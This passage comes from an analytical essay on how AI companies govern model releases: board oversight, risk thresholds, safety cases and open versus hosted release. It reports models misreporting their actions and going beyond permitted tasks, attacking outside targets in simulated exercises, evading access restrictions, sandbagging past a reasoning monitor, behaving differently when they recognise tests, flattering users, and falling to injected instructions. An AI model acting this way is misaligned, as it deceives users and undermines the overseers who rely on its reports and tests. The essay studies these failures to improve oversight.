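Google DeepMind's framework mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so a reader couldn't tell who might stop a release. Meta's framework described its decision process in more detail and mentioned a leadership team involved in it, but committed to no internal audit and little board oversight. Meta scored slightly higher than DeepMind overall, but another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted more than the companies' written frameworks.

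The scores don't measure how well the companies behave, because a company could have strong internal checks that it doesn't publish, or publish checks that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's release of its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that xAI had promised in its framework. The low scores are also relative to an ideal that older industries took decades to develop. The ranking also calls for caution because SaferAI, the organisation where the researchers did the work, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

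### GPT-4 in India

An approval process can fail because nobody submits the model for approval. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the then unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

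Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model, and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

The Deployment Safety Board's authority depended on Microsoft bringing the model to it. Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, so it could start a test on its own. The size of the test may have made it seem like ordinary product development, but a harmful answer affects a user in India the same way whether the company calls the product a test or a release. To prevent tests without the board's approval, a company could count any public use as a release, or block its servers from running a new model for outside users until the board has recorded its approval.

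OpenAI's directors learned of the episode informally. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that an employee mentioned it to one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting, where nobody had raised it.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples at the time. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss him, and as directors of a nonprofit they had no duty to maximise the investors' profits.

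Helen Toner, one of the four, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had not known in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and had found out on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Hagey reported more specific complaints. By her account, Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Altman also told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he didn't recognise that advice.

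OpenAI's later leadership disputed that the crisis was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the company. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Those findings are compatible with Toner's main complaint, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews can't oversee releases properly, even if every model so far has been safe.

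Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in the company, offered them jobs. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him stepped down.

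### Staff, investors and founders

This episode shows that a board can lose even when nobody disputes its right to decide. Critics of formal oversight conclude that a board's legal powers matter little when the staff, the money and the computers can go elsewhere, but the episode is weaker evidence that every board would lose. The directors had made their position much harder by refusing to explain their decision, and employees had little reason to give up their jobs and savings for it. The board was also dismissing a popular chief executive, which is more drastic than delaying a model by six weeks.

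Anthropic's voting structure addresses only part of this problem, because shareholders can't remove the directors but can still sell their shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a short delay to a release. A long delay could make it harder to pay for computing power in later years, and would probably reduce the value of employees' shares, most of which they can't yet sell.

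The founders pose a different problem, because Anthropic's structure is meant to give them power. If all seven wanted a release, they might include both the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive, and they could also choose three of the directors. The safeguard would then be four directors chosen by the Trust, who rely partly on the founders' staff for information.

Employees can also help an oversight body, since they are often the first to know that a company has skipped a review. OpenAI's directors learned of the India test from an employee, but only because one of them happened to meet the employee in a hallway. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave staff a more dependable way to report breaches. They could report anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, with protection from retaliation, and could take complaints about the officer to the directors. Stelling and colleagues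 gave Anthropic 90% for this and OpenAI 25%, because OpenAI's framework had a policy for raising concerns but didn't promise to protect the people who used it.

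## How test results become a decision

Whoever decides on a release has to turn a set of test results into a yes or a no. Older industries have a standard process for this, and Ziosi and colleagues go through it stage by stage to find where AI companies depart from it.

The organisation compares its estimate of each risk with a limit it set beforehand. If a risk exceeds its limit, engineers add safeguards and estimate the risk again. They repeat this until the risk falls below the limit or the organisation gives up on the release. Only a system that passes reaches the deployment decision, where someone determines who may use it and on what terms.

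The limit is called a risk acceptance criterion. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many safety standards also include a middle range, where operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

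### From a score to a risk

AI companies rarely have a limit of this kind, partly because a test score doesn't measure risk. Northmoor's engineers found that Tern could write working attack code for 12 out of 100 software flaws. To estimate the risk from that result, they would need to know how many criminals would use Tern, what else those criminals need, and how well their victims defend themselves.

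Ziosi and colleagues describe an emerging method for estimating this. Researchers choose a scenario, such as criminals locking small firms' computers and demanding a ransom, and break it into steps. They estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, then use test scores and expert opinion to estimate how much the model would change that rate. Suppose 200 gangs each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Victims lose $5 million a year. If Tern raised the success rate to 6%, they would lose $6 million.

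Northmoor could now describe Tern's risk as $6 million or as $1 million. The smaller figure is the marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline, and many AI companies prefer it. They disagree on the baseline, which may be the world without AI, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model. If five releases in a row each add one percentage point to the success rate, it doubles to 10%, but each release's marginal risk compared with the previous model is only $1 million.

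### Capability thresholds

Because these estimates are so uncertain, developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Once a model reaches a set level of ability, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. Testers can measure ability before a release, but nobody knows at that point how many attackers there will be. Reaching a threshold, however, shows that a harm is possible without showing how likely it is.

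Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Under their 2025 frameworks, Meta would halt a release or stop development at some thresholds, while OpenAI and Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards at each higher level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a good example of how a threshold works in practice. GPT-6 Astra is a model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The company's High threshold for biology asks whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI can't test that directly for every model, so it relies partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and sets a mark on each that would suggest High ability. The results of three of them were:

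| Test | Mark suggesting High ability | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |

Astra declined to answer many questions on the last of these tests, so its result depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. Astra falls well short of the mark if refusals count as wrong, and passes easily if they count as correct. OpenAI counted them as correct to avoid underestimating the model, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Astra also exceeded the mark on the fourth test. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, but noted that later laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

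Counting refusals this way creates a kind of safety margin, a gap between the measured result and the point at which the developer acts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for such a margin, which should allow for improvements in the model after testing, testers who fail to draw out the model's full ability, and users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often lack one. A wider margin delays more harmless models but lets fewer dangerous ones through, so the right size depends partly on how the company weighs those two mistakes.

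### Adding up different risks

A model can pass every individual check and still be too risky overall. Suppose Northmoor accepts any single risk with less than a 1% chance per year of causing a serious accident, and finds ten independent risks of 0.9% each. All ten pass, but the chance of at least one accident in the year is 1 − 0.991^10, or about 8.6%.

That sum works only because the ten accidents are similar. It is much harder to add a risk of fraud to a risk of death, or to the slow loss of trust in photographs. An organisation can weight each risk and add up the results, but it has to choose the weights. Some industries allow a new risk if the organisation has reduced another by at least as much. That may be reasonable when the same people face both risks, but less so when a hospital's patients benefit and the people shown in faked sexual images are harmed. Ziosi and colleagues report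 that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time and say little about the total. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a model.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose Northmoor tests Tern 3,000 times for a serious failure and never sees one. This result puts an upper bound on how often Tern might fail this way, but doesn't rule the failure out.

If Tern fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. If Tern's true failure rate were higher than that, 3,000 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

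A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true number might be zero, but Northmoor can't tell from the test. To bring the bound down to ten failures in 10 million uses, it would need 3 million clean trials. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the aviation limit would take 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for more than 340 years. Whether 10,000 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. A tool that omits a drug 10,000 times may have killed people, while a chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film that often has done little harm.

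The calculation also makes generous assumptions, including that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, for which the bound is about 10%. Attackers are a further problem because they search repeatedly for inputs that make a model fail. In one set of tests in the OpenAI report, an outside firm hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while working. The firm estimated that 8.5% of attacks would succeed at least once within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

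OpenAI also had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 real tasks that employees had given to its coding tool, using simulated replies from other software. An automated monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without permission. It found no cases in the most severe category, misconduct that forms part of a broader plan. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound for that category is about 0.0055%, or roughly 550 cases in 10 million similar tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognised every case. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

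### When the model can tell it is a test

This assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. Suppose Tern recognised half of its 3,000 trials as tests and was careful only in those. Only the other 1,500 trials would be informative, and the bound on its failure rate in ordinary use would double to 0.2%. If Tern recognised every trial, the clean result would give no bound on that rate.

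Testers can check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore didn't think Astra's low rates of misconduct were substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. These percentages may miss cases where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it.

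A model that recognises a test might also behave worse than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises that appeared to give it internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Everything outside the exercise was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much less worrying. But AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real security incidents.

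A model may also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning detected less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag. This makes a low score on a dangerous-ability test harder to rely on, though it doesn't show that Astra ever sandbagged without being told to.

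Testers can reduce the doubt about whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. They can base tests on real work, as OpenAI did with its employees' tasks, and they can check whether a result changes when they exclude runs in which the model mentioned a test. When OpenAI excluded those runs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither method removes the doubt completely, so someone has to decide how much to accept. A cautious company would assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless there is good evidence that it doesn't.

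### Weighing benefit against harm

Even if a company knew an AI system's failure rate exactly, it would still have to decide whether the benefits justified the risk. The simplest rule is to deploy the system if the expected benefit is greater than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

Suppose Northmoor expects 10 million uses of Tern in a year, each worth 50 cents to the user, for a total benefit of $5 million. If 0.1% of uses fail and each failure costs somebody $300, the expected harm is $3 million, so under the rule Northmoor should release Tern. If each failure costs $1,000, the expected harm is $10 million and Northmoor should hold Tern back. But if Northmoor's engineers think the true failure rate is probably closer to 0.01%, the expected harm at $1,000 per failure falls to $1 million, and Northmoor should release Tern after all.

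The test results don't determine which of these calculations to use. Somebody has to put a price on harms such as a leaked medical record to choose between $300 and $1,000. Somebody also has to decide how much caution Northmoor owes the people it might harm, which determines whether to use the upper bound or the engineers' best guess. The rule also lets a gain for users cancel out a loss for bystanders who never agreed to the bargain. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people as equivalent to one certain death, although many people would give up much more to avoid the catastrophe.

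Northmoor should also compare releasing Tern now with releasing it later. A six-week delay would cost users about $580,000 in lost benefits. Waiting would be worthwhile if the engineers could use that time to halve a failure rate of 0.1%, which would prevent $1.5 million of harm a year at $300 per failure.

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, partly because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. They mention an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does reasonably well in most of them. This method is largely untested for frontier AI, and someone would still have to decide which futures are plausible and what counts as doing well. Cost-benefit analysis is still useful for locating disagreements. If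 two managers reach different answers, they can use it to see whether they disagree about how often the system will fail or about how bad a failure would be.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other industries have used safety cases for decades. Some researchers propose that a safety case for frontier AI should explain why the chance of a catastrophe will stay below an acceptable level for as long as the model is in use.

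Northmoor's safety case for its 50 business customers might claim that Tern won't give criminals significant help during the next six months. That claim would depend on four others: that Northmoor has checked each customer's identity, that the filter stops 99 harmful requests in 100, that staff read the logs every day, and that nobody else can reach the model. Each needs its own evidence. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then look for the weakest claim.

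As of April 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind planned to use safety cases for particular risks, according to Ziosi and colleagues. OpenAI has since adopted safety cases for training as well. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November 2026 statement, the company requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this will slow its releases.

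Safety cases work best for mature technology whose failures engineers understand. They can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, and a long, well-organised document may make readers more confident than they should be. The developer usually writes the safety case and has a reason to want it to succeed. Reviewers can partly correct for this by arguing the opposite case, but only if they have enough time and access to find evidence for it.

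### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, a month before it released Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them, without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

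The early tests showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and hacking, but they didn't establish that it met either condition. OpenAI still paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself. Another company with the same results could have continued until somebody proved that the model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

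OpenAI was already cautious because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, based on evidence it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also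 gained full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI had to judge whether these results were enough to classify the model as Critical, because the definition requires attacks on "many" systems but gives no number.

OpenAI then had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters and monitors were meant to catch much of the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that has no numerical threshold.

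OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could ask it to review code for security problems, but not to write attacks. A small group of testers had access to more advanced functions, which OpenAI planned to offer to other trusted users later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses.

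OpenAI also released Astra even though one result was worse than Sol's. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's did, and that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI accepted this because its alignment tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But several of those test results relied on reading the model's reasoning, so they become less certain as that reasoning becomes less informative.

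Sol was also a low standard for comparison on some of these tests. On especially difficult hacking tasks, OpenAI planted a decoy system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55% of runs at the highest setting, and Astra never did. When Astra ran into a warning or an access restriction during ordinary work tasks, it still tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. A model that breaks rules less often can still be more dangerous if it can do more damage each time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reported that AISI had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks on other people's software, so Astra did not do better than Sol on every test.

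OpenAI later made a different choice about another model rated Critical. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted security professionals. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped produce working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI had offered the first model to the public with its most dangerous functions blocked. The Critical rating meant that both models needed strong safeguards, but OpenAI still had to decide how to release each one.

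### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user.

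Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the tests had also found an improvement, as the new model was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. The two results may be related, because a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going when the obstacle is a rule. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and communicating with users.

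OpenAI had to decide what standard to apply and whether more persistence could make up for less honesty. It decided that persistence couldn't, and kept the underlying model for further work. None of these press accounts gives a failure rate or a cut-off, so readers can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standard.

OpenAI released a model that it considered critically dangerous, then held back its successor over less dramatic faults. One explanation for the difference is that OpenAI could block requests to write attacks and still offer a useful product. Dishonesty about completed work would be much harder to block because it could happen in any task, and a user who receives a false report may have no reason to question it. OpenAI may also have been influenced by how each model compared with the previous one. In its own tests, Astra behaved better than Sol, while GPT-6.1 Astra behaved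 worse than Astra. If that comparison was the deciding factor, OpenAI's standard for alignment was partly a standard of improvement, which is easier to apply than an absolute limit but is a weaker guide to how much risk remains.

### Marking their own work

OpenAI defined the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests, decided that Astra had reached it, and then decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It also stood to profit from the release. A company in this position could choose convenient tests, interpret vague words in its own favour, or change the rules.

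Companies do change their rules. Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a revision in August, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. A revision could make the rules stricter, but the timing gives outsiders reason to check whether it does.

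Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that developers know their models best, and that without these thresholds there would often be no agreed limit. The thresholds have also led OpenAI to delay work on Astra and to add monitoring that, according to Constantin, has a computing overhead of about 20%. The framework in force was more than a year old when Astra's results came in, so OpenAI couldn't have written it to suit them. Publishing the rules in advance also lets outsiders notice when a company departs from them.

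OpenAI also allowed some outside testing and published unfavourable findings, including those from AISI's simulated attacks. But Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and AISI couldn't complete some of its planned tests of how well monitors could oversee the model. Both organisations could inform OpenAI's decision but not make it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the audit covers, and may be able to stop the auditor from publishing bad results.

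The reply therefore shows that a company's own thresholds can restrain it when its leaders take them seriously. It doesn't show that the thresholds are right, because the people who would suffer from a mistake didn't help choose them. An AI regulator couldn't simply set an acceptable accident rate, as aviation regulators do, because nobody yet knows how to convert a level such as Critical into a reliable estimate of how often people will be harmed.

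## How widely to release a model, and how to withdraw it

OpenAI's restricted releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are two of many ways to partially release a model. How a developer releases a model determines how much it can learn about the model's use, and how much of the release it can withdraw if its tests were misleading.

### From no release to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Several levels depend on where the model runs. With hosted access, people use a model on the developer's servers through a website or app. An application programming interface (API) also keeps the model on those servers, but lets other companies' software send it requests. With downloadable access, people run the model on their own computers.

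| Form of release | Who gains access | What the developer can still see | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Some or all of its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Everything except harm already done |
| Staged | A group that grows over time, or the public, with a stronger version at each stage | Depends on whether it hosts the model | It can cancel the next stage, but can withdraw earlier ones only if it hosts them |
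| Hosted | The public or approved users | Requests and answers | It can tighten filters, block users or switch the model off |
| API | Companies that build on the model, and researchers who test it | Requests and the account that sent them, but not always the person behind them | The same, though customers' products may stop working |
| Downloadable | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | Very little | It can stop distributing the model, but can't recall copies |
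| Fully open | Anyone, along with the data and code used to build the model | Very little | The same as for a downloadable model |

A developer can also restrict the hosted, API and downloadable forms to people it has approved. This works best when the developer runs the model, because it can later revoke a user's access. Restricting downloads is less reliable, since an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague. A plan to release a model in stages can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after that, before their planned release.

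Running the largest models takes more computing power than most people own, so not everyone can use them even when their weights are open. But a criminal group that can rent enough computing power can use such a model without the developer ever seeing a request.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that developers should think less about which information to publish and more about what people can do with a model. A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights, which are a file they could copy.

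Publishing only part of the information needed to use a model is a poor way to prevent misuse, because it doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute online could use the full model, including to produce offensive text, while the rest couldn't use it even for harmless purposes.

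Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification controls stop people from removing the use controls, for example by retraining the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Some use controls are rules rather than features of the model. If Northmoor didn't want Tern to diagnose patients, it could turn away customers who planned to use Tern that way, instead of removing medicine from the training data. OpenAI set similar rules for its language model GPT-3, allowing low-risk uses such as picking out keywords, banning spam, and judging uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It could enforce these rules because it ran the model and could see what customers did with it.

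Hosting still has limitations. A customer can collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy. Limiting the number of requests slows this down but doesn't always prevent it. Monitoring has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customers' data for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. The statement acknowledges that this policy hurt the company with customers. Hosting also doesn't suit products that must keep working when they lose their internet connection, such as self-driving cars.

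### The value of being able to withdraw

Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 40% chance that it has a flaw that also causes 30 units of harm per period. If it does, the flaw becomes obvious at the end of the first period.

If the developer publishes the weights, people use the model in both periods whether or not it is flawed. The expected value is 2 × (10 − 0.4 × 30), or −4.

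If the developer hosts the model, the first period has the same expected value, 10 − 12 = −2. But the developer then withdraws the model if it is flawed. There is a 60% chance that it isn't, and if so it brings 10 units in the second period, so that period is worth 6 on average. The total expected value is −2 + 6 = +4.

The same test results and 40% estimate therefore justify hosting the model but rule out publishing it. If p is the probability of a flaw, publishing is worth 20 − 60p on average and hosting is worth 20 − 40p. Publishing is beneficial on average only if p is below one third, and hosting only if p is below one half. A developer whose estimate is between one third and one half should host the model but not publish it.

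If the developer gives the model to only a tenth of its users in the first period, the expected loss falls from 2 units to 0.2, and the total rises further, to +5.8. This assumes that the flaw would show up just as reliably among fewer people, which is reasonable for a common flaw but not for a rare one. If no flaw appeared, the developer could publish the weights in the second period without lowering that total, so limited access can be a step towards open weights as well as an alternative to them.

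The sums also depend on somebody noticing the flaw and acting on it. If the chance of that is q, hosting is worth −4 + 8q, which is positive only when q is above one half. A developer that keeps no useful records, or whose managers ignore bad news, may benefit little from being able to withdraw a model. Withdrawal also takes away a tool that customers rely on, and it can't disable attack code that the model has already written.

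### The case for open weights

In the example, both forms of release have the same benefit, which advocates of open weights would dispute. If publishing the model raised its benefit above 14 units per period, publishing would be worth more than hosting, even with the same chance of harm.

Some of the extra benefit would come from independent scrutiny. Researchers who can download a model can study it in ways that a website doesn't allow, without asking the developer's permission. Solaiman points out that large companies rarely employ the people whom their systems harm most, and that a system shaped by fewer perspectives is more likely to work badly for some groups. The BigScience project was more open. More than 1,000 researchers built its language model BLOOM in public, with over 30 working groups covering topics from the choice of training data to the model's carbon footprint.

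Open weights may also spread power beyond the few companies that could otherwise decide which uses to allow. A clinic with its own copy can keep using a model after the developer goes bankrupt or doubles its prices. Small laboratories may publish weights partly because running a secure service for outside users is expensive.

Shevlane doubts that open release spreads power as much as it appears to. Giving everyone a copy lets each person use the model as they like, but doesn't give anyone a say over how other people use it. Open release also makes it harder for a community to set rules that everyone must follow. Powerful people are often better placed to use a technology too. For example, an employer can use AI to watch its staff more easily than the staff can use it to watch their employer. Shevlane accepts that structured access could leave too much power with developers, and suggests that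 governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access.

This is a good reply to the claim that open weights are democratic in themselves, but a weaker one to the case for independent scrutiny. Researchers could run their tools on a hosted model, as Shevlane proposes, but unless somebody obliges the developer to give researchers access, it can choose those least likely to embarrass it. The argument for open weights is therefore strongest where a serious flaw is unlikely, or where releasing the model adds little harm because equally capable ones can already be downloaded. It is weakest for a model with a new and dangerous ability.

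### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. OpenAI feared that people would misuse the model, for example to write convincing fake news, and expected the smaller versions to be less useful for this. Between releases, its staff and outside partners studied the possible harms.

The smaller versions were also worse at most other things, so holding back the largest one withheld useful abilities along with dangerous ones. Shevlane calls size a very imprecise way of controlling use, and doesn't count GPT-2 as structured access because nothing stopped people from modifying the versions they had. OpenAI could have cancelled the later stages if it had found serious misuse, but it couldn't have recalled the versions it had already released. The delay gave OpenAI time for research, and by the end anyone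 could download the full model.

Researchers disagreed about the release, though some still recommended staged releases afterwards. Solaiman found that developers restricted access to language models more often in the following years. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation.

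In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too powerful for a broad release. It gave these companies the model so that they could strengthen their defences before such abilities became common. The programme's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to a copy of its home page in Robelk's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*.

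A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept the same division in September, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

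Anthropic's method separated dangerous uses from harmless ones much better than OpenAI's had. Programmers using Fable 5 got a highly capable model that refused some requests, whereas users of the smallest GPT-2 got a worse model for every purpose. Anthropic could also still switch its models off. The delay also helped the partners, who could repair their software before attackers had the same tools.

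The drawback of restricting access to Mythos was that Anthropic decided who would be defended first. Large technology companies were among the partners, while a small hospital running old software had to wait for its suppliers to fix the flaws. Restricting access also doesn't guarantee secrecy. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although the report came from a single source and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter.

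### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

A developer that can withdraw a model still has to decide what to monitor, how serious a problem must be before it acts, and who gives the order. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's users found a problem that its tests had missed.

On 25 April, OpenAI released an update meant to improve GPT-4o's personality. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After the update, ChatGPT began to flatter people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Many users complained, and FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) says the company began restoring the earlier version three days after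 the release.

OpenAI later said that, before the release, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. But its other tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their responses with those of people using the old one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these results persuaded OpenAI to release the new version despite the testers' doubts.

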